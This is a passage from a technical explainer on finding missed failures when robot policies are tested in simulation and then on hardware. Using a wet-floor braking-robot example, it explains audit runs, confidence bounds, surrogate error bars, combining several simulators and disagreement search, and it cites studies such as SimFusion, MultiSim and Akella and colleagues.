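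Real trials can also be chosen without a simulator. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a surrogate to decide which conditions to test next on a robot arm, and needs at least 20 to 40 per cent fewer trials than random testing to describe how well the arm performs. Because it aims to measure performance accurately across all conditions, it may run many trials in conditions that aren't dangerous.

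Kim plans a larger test of simulated failure boundaries, with 500 trials on a real Franka Panda arm. The trials would sample both the safe and the dangerous regions that ROBOGATE found in simulation, so Kim could count missed failures as well as false alarms.

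## How a dangerous difference between levels goes unseen, and how to test for it

A tester with 500 real trials can run many of them where the simulator predicts no trouble. When there are only 20 or 30, most go to the scenarios that look worst, and the search can end without finding a failure even though the robot has a serious fault.

Suppose tests showed that the braking robot hits the person above 1.92 m/s, and the tester set a speed limit of 1.8 m/s, which leaves a margin of 0.15 m. Nobody noticed that a strip covering 5 per cent of the floor is wet. As in the earlier wet-floor example, the robot brakes there at only 1 m/s², so its margin is

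1.5 − 0.3v − v²/2

This is negative above 1.46 m/s. At the speed limit it is −0.66 m, and the robot is still moving at 1.15 m/s when it hits the person.

A scenario now consists of two numbers, the robot's position and its speed. If all positions and all speeds from 0.5 to 1.8 m/s are equally likely, 26 per cent of scenarios are faster than 1.46 m/s. Of those, 5 per cent are on the strip, so 1.3 per cent of all scenarios fail. A robot that meets 20 people a day would hit one about every four days. Yet 20 random target runs miss the fault 77 per cent of the time, and it takes 227 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

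### Only simulated failures reach the robot

The kinematic simulator's margins never fall below 0.96 m at the permitted speeds, on or off the strip, so a tester who tries only simulated failures on the robot will never test the strip. If every target run repeats a simulated failure, the tester has made this mistake. Testers can check for missed failures by rerunning some randomly chosen simulated passes on the target, as Sorokin and colleagues did for SimFusion.

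### The simulator leaves out the variable that matters

Random reruns help only if they can include the wet strip. If position isn't one of the numbers that define a scenario, and the tester always runs the robot in the same dry corner, testing a thousand random speeds won't reveal the fault.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, tested whether the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, could hold a commanded walking speed. In simulation, it passed narrowly, with a lowest margin of 0.014 m/s. In the lab, the real robot failed at full forward speed, with a margin of −0.045 m/s. The researchers think the likely cause was the battery, since the motors lose power as it runs down. The search could not vary the battery's charge because the commanded speed was the only variable in the scenario.

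A missing variable may first show up as an outlier. If speed is the only variable in the braking robot's scenarios, repeated runs at 1.8 m/s in random places give margins of about 0.15 m, but about one run in 20 gives −0.66 m. Noise of 5 cm can't explain that result, and a tester who discards it as a faulty measurement loses the only evidence of the strip. Results that change with the place, the day or the battery's charge also suggest a missing variable.

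A more systematic check is to list the differences between the levels before testing, and mark each one as part of the scenario, held fixed or ignored. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, including the scenario, the other road users, perception and localization. One test can mix real and simulated components, such as a real car in virtual traffic, so it makes sense to check each one separately. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study at several companies that test self-driving systems, mentioned sensor behaviour, materials and reflections among the differences between simulation and reality. They also judged fidelity by purpose, so a simulator that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

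### Confident predictions between runs

Even when position is part of the scenario, a surrogate can make wrong predictions for the wet strip with very little uncertainty. Suppose a 5 m strip of a 100 m corridor is wet. The tester runs the robot at 1.8 m/s at 11 positions, 10 m apart, and the strip lies midway between two of them. All 11 runs give a margin of 0.15 m, so the discrepancy looks constant, and a Gaussian process fitted to these runs will model it as varying slowly along the corridor.

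Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.5 m before any runs, and its kernel is proportional to exp(−d²/1800), where d is the distance in metres between two positions. The two nearest runs reduce the standard deviation at the centre of the strip to 0.01 m. The model predicts a margin of 0.15 m there, but the real margin is −0.66 m.

Very small error bars in places where nobody has run the robot are a warning sign. A tester can check them by refitting the model with a kernel that falls off over the size of the smallest hazard worth finding. With exp(−d²/12.5), the standard deviation at the centre of the strip rises to 0.49 m, and the model gives a 38 per cent chance of a collision. The slowly varying version fits the 11 runs better, so the tester has to choose the shorter distance by judging how small a hazard could be.

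### Runs and correlations in the wrong places

Searching for the lowest margin puts target runs in scenarios that already look bad. This can help in the corridor. If all 20 runs are at 1.8 m/s in random positions, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one hits the strip, compared with 23 per cent when the speeds are also random. But if the simulator includes a blind corner at one end of the corridor, where the robot detects people late, the search will concentrate on the corner and is unlikely to try the strip.

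A plot of the target runs shows the large areas they miss. When a scenario has too many parameters to plot, the tester can draw random scenarios and measure how far each is from the nearest target run. A coverage term like the one Parashar and colleagues use helps spread the runs out.

Rare wet-floor scenarios also barely lower the overall correlation between the simulated and real margins, which is 0.96 over all positions and permitted speeds. Between 1.46 and 1.8 m/s, the only speeds at which a collision is possible, the correlation is 0.61. Within that range, the simulated margin has no correlation with whether the robot hits the person, because that depends only on whether the floor is wet. The correlation near failures in the nuPlan driving tests was similarly low, at about 0.15.

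When a tester recalculates the correlation among the dangerous scenarios, it is better to select them by the surrogate's prediction, or by a number such as speed, so that the group includes both passes and failures at the target level. In SimFusion's paired runs, the distances to other road users matched more closely in scenarios that failed in both simulators than in those that passed in both. This closer match doesn't show that the surrogate catches failures, because scenarios that failed in both simulators can't include a failure the surrogate missed.

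### Several simulators with one blind spot

A second simulator seems an obvious safeguard. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions, in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity. They tested every road in both simulators, then grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the sharpest bend. For each group, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so the combined rate is high only if the car often fails in both. They compared this rate with failures in a third simulator, a digital twin of a 1:16 scale car.

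In four of the six cases, the combined rate correlated better with the twin's failure rate than either simulator's own rate did. On average, its correlation was only 0.006 higher than the better simulator's but 0.09 higher than the worse one's. Combining the rates therefore mainly protects against picking the worse simulator. That protection is useful because a tester usually can't tell in advance which simulator is worse.

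The simulators predicted less well for networks that drove better. One version of each network used plain simulated images and completed 69 per cent of a set of test roads on average. The other used images that a neural network had altered to look real, and completed 95 per cent. The combined rate correlated with the twin at 0.57 to 0.71 for the first version and 0.42 to 0.46 for the second. The change of images may explain some of the drop in correlation, but rare failures are also harder to predict.

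Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates is a poor way to find missed failures. If no run on a group of roads fails in BeamNG, the group's combined rate is zero even if every run fails in Udacity. To catch such cases, a tester can instead use 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This value is high if either rate is high, so it gives more false alarms, which target runs can then rule out.

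Neither formula helps with a hazard that both simulators leave out. Suppose each simulator misses 30 per cent of real failures. If the misses are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent. But if wet floors cause 20 per cent of real failures and neither simulator models water, both miss all of those failures, and so would a third simulator without water. Biagiola and colleagues gave all three of their simulators the same scene, a two-lane asphalt road on a flat green plane. This made the comparison fair, but none of the three could then show a failure caused by, say, a wet road.

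The right pair of simulators also depends on the system under test. In the MultiSim experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, failures found with BeamNG and the Donkey simulator recurred in the third simulator 99 and 98 per cent of the time for two networks, but only 26 per cent of the time for another. For that network, BeamNG and Udacity reached 80 per cent. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the first pair differs more in physics and the second more in rendering, so each exposes different faults. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but it suggests that listing what the simulators have in common is a sensible check, because agreement between them is no evidence about anything they all leave out.

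### When the best simulator stands in for the robot

Biagiola and colleagues use the Donkey simulator as the target level, while MultiSim treats it as one of three equal simulators, so a simulator can be the target in a study without being especially realistic. To support their choice, Biagiola and colleagues cite earlier work in which the distributions of steering angles in this simulator and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable. The simulator and the car can still fail differently, as Stocco and colleagues showed in tests on a similar small car.

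Shahrooei and colleagues tested controllers trained for the simulator used as the target level. Another risk is that a controller may learn to exploit an error in its training simulator, and the resulting behaviour would then pass as correct in a test there.

Formal guarantees have the same limitation. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) calculates how much a simple mathematical model can differ from a high-fidelity simulator for each state and command. A controller designed to allow for that difference should work on the real robot only if the simulator closely resembles reality, which the calculation doesn't test.

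The sign of this mistake is a claim of confirmed or validated failures without any hardware runs. The best check is to repeat some scenarios on the robot, including some that passed in simulation. If that is too dangerous, the report should name the simulator, as in "no failure found in CARLA", so that readers don't mistake the result for evidence about the physical robot.

### Audit runs and what they can show

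An audit run tests a scenario drawn at random from the conditions the robot will meet, without regard to the surrogate's prediction. If n audit runs reveal no missed failure, the highest rate of missed failures consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this to the braking robot, with 310 seconds for each trial, including resetting and charging:

| Audit runs without a missed failure | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that this many runs would hit the wet-strip fault | Time |
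|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 12% | 0.9 h |
| 30 | 9.5% | 33% | 2.6 h |
| 100 | 3.0% | 73% | 8.6 h |
| 300 | 1.0% | 98% | 26 h |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 258 h |

Thirty runs would probably miss the wet strip, and even 300 clean runs are consistent with a collision in one of every 100 encounters. Audits on a physical robot therefore can't show that serious failures are rare enough to accept. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, or 108 days of continuous testing, to show a rate below one in 10,000.

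Audits are much better at exposing a bad simulator. In the study of corrupted camera images, 29 per cent of the simulated passes failed in reality, and in the study of the camera-guided rover, 47 per cent did. At either rate, rerunning ten random passes has at least a 97 per cent chance of revealing a missed failure. Even at the 7 per cent rate from the track tests with a real car, 30 reruns have an 87 per cent chance. An audit of 10 to 30 runs is a reasonable minimum for any search that relies on a simulator, and takes less than three hours in this example.

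The bound depends on how the tester draws the scenarios. If they all come from one dry room, it covers only that room. If they come only from simulated passes, it limits the share of those passes that fail in real trials, not the share of all scenarios. The tester should also fix the number of runs and draw the scenarios before seeing any results, and shouldn't replace a scenario just because it is awkward to set up. One missed failure in 30 runs raises the bound from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent. If the tester then corrects the fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different robot.

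### Comparing margins with predictions

An audit run is more informative if the tester records the surrogate's prediction beforehand and compares it with the measured margin. At 1.2 m/s on the wet strip, the robot stops 0.42 m short of the person, which is a pass. But the surrogate predicted 0.78 m, and 5 cm of noise can't explain the difference.

On the strip, the margin is v²/4 below its dry value. Above 0.8 m/s, the drop is at least 0.16 m, more than three times the noise. A random run has a 3.8 per cent chance of being on the strip at such a speed. A tester who compares margins therefore needs 77 runs for a 95 per cent chance of noticing the problem, instead of the 227 needed when looking only at passes and failures. Comparing margins works only if the surrogate predicts dry margins to within a few centimetres.

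The same comparison tests the error bars. For each run, the tester divides the prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, including noise. If the model is right, about 95 per cent of these ratios lie between −2 and 2. Out of 30 runs, one or two outside that range are normal, while five or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. A single run can also be enough to reject the model if its error is very large. At 1.8 m/s on the strip, the error is 0.81 m, which is about 16 standard deviations for a model uncertainty of 1 cm and 5 cm of noise.

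The test runs should resemble the scenarios the tester will use the model for. One good way to get them is to hold back all the existing runs from one room, surface or day. Holding back a random tenth is a weaker test, because each held-back run probably closely resembles some of the runs that remain.

SimFusion shows how a classifier's performance can change once a search begins. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, the classifier for the pedestrian task recognized 97 per cent of the scenarios in which the two simulators agreed. Sorokin and colleagues then took a random sample of scenarios from the searches and ran each in the simulator that hadn't yet run it. Here the classifier recognized only 72 per cent of the agreements, though its predictions of agreement were right nearly as often as before (76 per cent, down from 79). Failing to recognize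 agreement mostly wastes target runs. The 24 per cent of agreement predictions that were wrong are more serious because they can hide failures. The paper describes the sample as ten scenarios per configuration, but ten or fewer predictions can't give a rate that rounds to 76 per cent, so the sample was probably larger.

### Searching for disagreement

An audit detects a fault only when a random run hits it. A tester can also search for the scenarios where the levels differ most, as Akella and colleagues did with the four-legged robot. They varied the commanded speed from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards. The robot had to avoid overshooting this speed by more than a set amount in the first half second, then stay close to it for another second.

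They used Bayesian optimization twice. One search looked for the lowest margin in simulation. The other ran the real robot as well and looked for the largest difference between its margin and the simulated one. The results combine in a simple inequality:

lowest real margin ≥ lowest simulated margin − largest difference

In the lab, the largest difference was 0.105 m/s, so the real margin could be as low as 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091 m/s. The lowest measured margin was −0.045 m/s. The bound is cautious because the lowest simulated margin and the largest difference can occur in different scenarios. Repeating the second search on grass, sand and a ramp gave larger differences, up to 0.127 m/s on the ramp. The failures there came from slipping, and the robot failed catastrophically twice. The search chose the speeds and directions most likely to make the robot slip or topple, so testers who copy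 the method should expect damage.

The guarantee behind the inequality assumes that the difference varies smoothly with the scenario. The tester has to supply a number, B, that limits how sharply it can vary, and Akella and colleagues used 1.5 for the real robot. They argue that some finite B exists for any continuous function, but some continuous functions have no finite B and can only be approximated by functions that do. The difference also jumps at the edge of a wet strip, so it isn't continuous there. They repeated the search in simulation, in 120 runs with six values of B, and the lowest margins were within 0.009 m/s of each other. This shows that the search is repeatable in that simulator, but it isn't evidence that the real difference is smooth.

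In the corridor, a disagreement search could therefore fail in the same way as an ordinary one. After 11 dry runs at 1.8 m/s, its surrogate would predict a difference of 0.81 m everywhere, with almost no uncertainty, so nothing would lead the search to test the strip. Disagreement search works better for differences that grow gradually with speed, load or slope.

The largest difference can also be harmless. It may occur where both margins are comfortable, or where the robot does better than the simulator. To look specifically for missed failures, a tester can instead search for the highest value of

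min(L, −H)

where L is the simulated margin and H the real one. This is positive only when the simulated run passes and the real one fails. On the wet strip at 1.8 m/s it is 0.66 m, the smaller of 0.96 and 0.66.

A tester can search for disagreements between two simulators without any risk to the robot. Sorokin and colleagues reversed MultiSim to look for roads on which two simulators disagreed, to collect training data for their classifier. Some of the disagreements followed a recognizable pattern. In BeamNG, one network's car sometimes moved into the left lane on a road segment shorter than 15 m that led into a left turn, while in Donkey it stayed in its lane. They also noticed that the car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the others. A tester who finds such a pattern can try one or two examples on the real robot to see which simulator is right.

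### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Full trials are slow, so Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared the model and the robot over short steps instead. They tested a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory, and a four-legged robot, as follows:

1. Send the robot to a random position and give it a random command. Record how far its state after one step of the model differs from the model's prediction.
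2. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference.
3. Simulate the robot with a random error of up to that size at every step, and test the controller in randomly arranged obstacle courses.

With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of further steps will have a difference larger than the largest found in N tested steps. This is the audit formula, with a difference above that maximum in place of a failure. For the wheeled robot, 600 steps gave a bound that should hold for 99.5 per cent of steps, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger set of 2,400 steps agreed with this bound. For the four-legged robot, 100 steps gave a bound for 97 per cent of steps.

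The controllers that did well in the simulations with added error then completed 40 real runs on the wheeled robot and 10 on the four-legged one without a failure. Those runs alone are compatible with failure rates of up to 7 per cent for the wheeled robot and 26 per cent for the four-legged one. Any argument for lower rates depends on the measured gap and its assumptions.

The samples must be independent draws from a fixed distribution that covers the conditions of use. If the test area had a wet strip on 5 per cent of its floor, 59 random steps would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on the strip. But a robot moving at a steady speed behaves much the same on a wet floor as on a dry one, so the sample would also need to include hard braking.

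The bound applies to single steps, but collisions happen over whole runs. If each step has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying within the bound and the steps are independent, a 200-step run has only a 37 per cent chance of staying within it throughout. At 97 per cent per step, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The method sets no limit on how large the difference can be in steps that exceed the bound.

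A test with random errors can also be too easy to pass. Each step gets a new random error, so the errors partly cancel, but weak brakes cause an error in the same direction every time. Over 200 steps, a steady error of 1 mm adds up to 200 mm, while random errors of plus or minus 1 mm typically add up to about 14 mm. A tester who suspects a steady error should simulate the worst constant error within the bound as well as random ones.

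### Where to spend the real trials

The number of runs needed to find the wet strip depends heavily on what the tester is willing to assume:

| Plan | Runs for at least a 95% chance of exposing the strip | Time | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions and speeds, verdicts only | 227 | 19.5 h | The draws match the conditions of use |
| Same runs, margins compared with predictions | 77 | 6.6 h | Also that dry predictions are accurate to a few centimetres |
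| Random positions, always at 1.8 m/s | 59 | 5.1 h | The highest speed is the most dangerous |
| Every 5 m, always at 1.8 m/s | 20 | 1.7 h | Also that the hazard is at least 5 m long |

For the braking robot, the evenly spaced runs are the best way to look for wet floors. They would work badly for a hazard that depends on the time of day, or one that appears only at low speed, such as a sensor that ignores slow-moving objects. The random runs are inefficient for finding any particular hazard but can expose ones that nobody has thought of. A tester with 50 trials might therefore make 20 evenly spaced runs at the speed limit and 30 random audit runs. The tester would compare margins with predictions in all 50, but only the audit runs would count towards the bound.

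A tester may also be able to measure the missing variable without a full trial. If they suspect the floor, they can brake the robot from a low speed every 5 m, with nobody in front of it, and calculate its deceleration. From 1 m/s, it stops in 0.25 m on the dry floor and 0.5 m on the wet strip, excluding reaction distance, so the difference is easy to see. These measurements stay useful after a software update that doesn't affect the brakes, but the audit has to start again.
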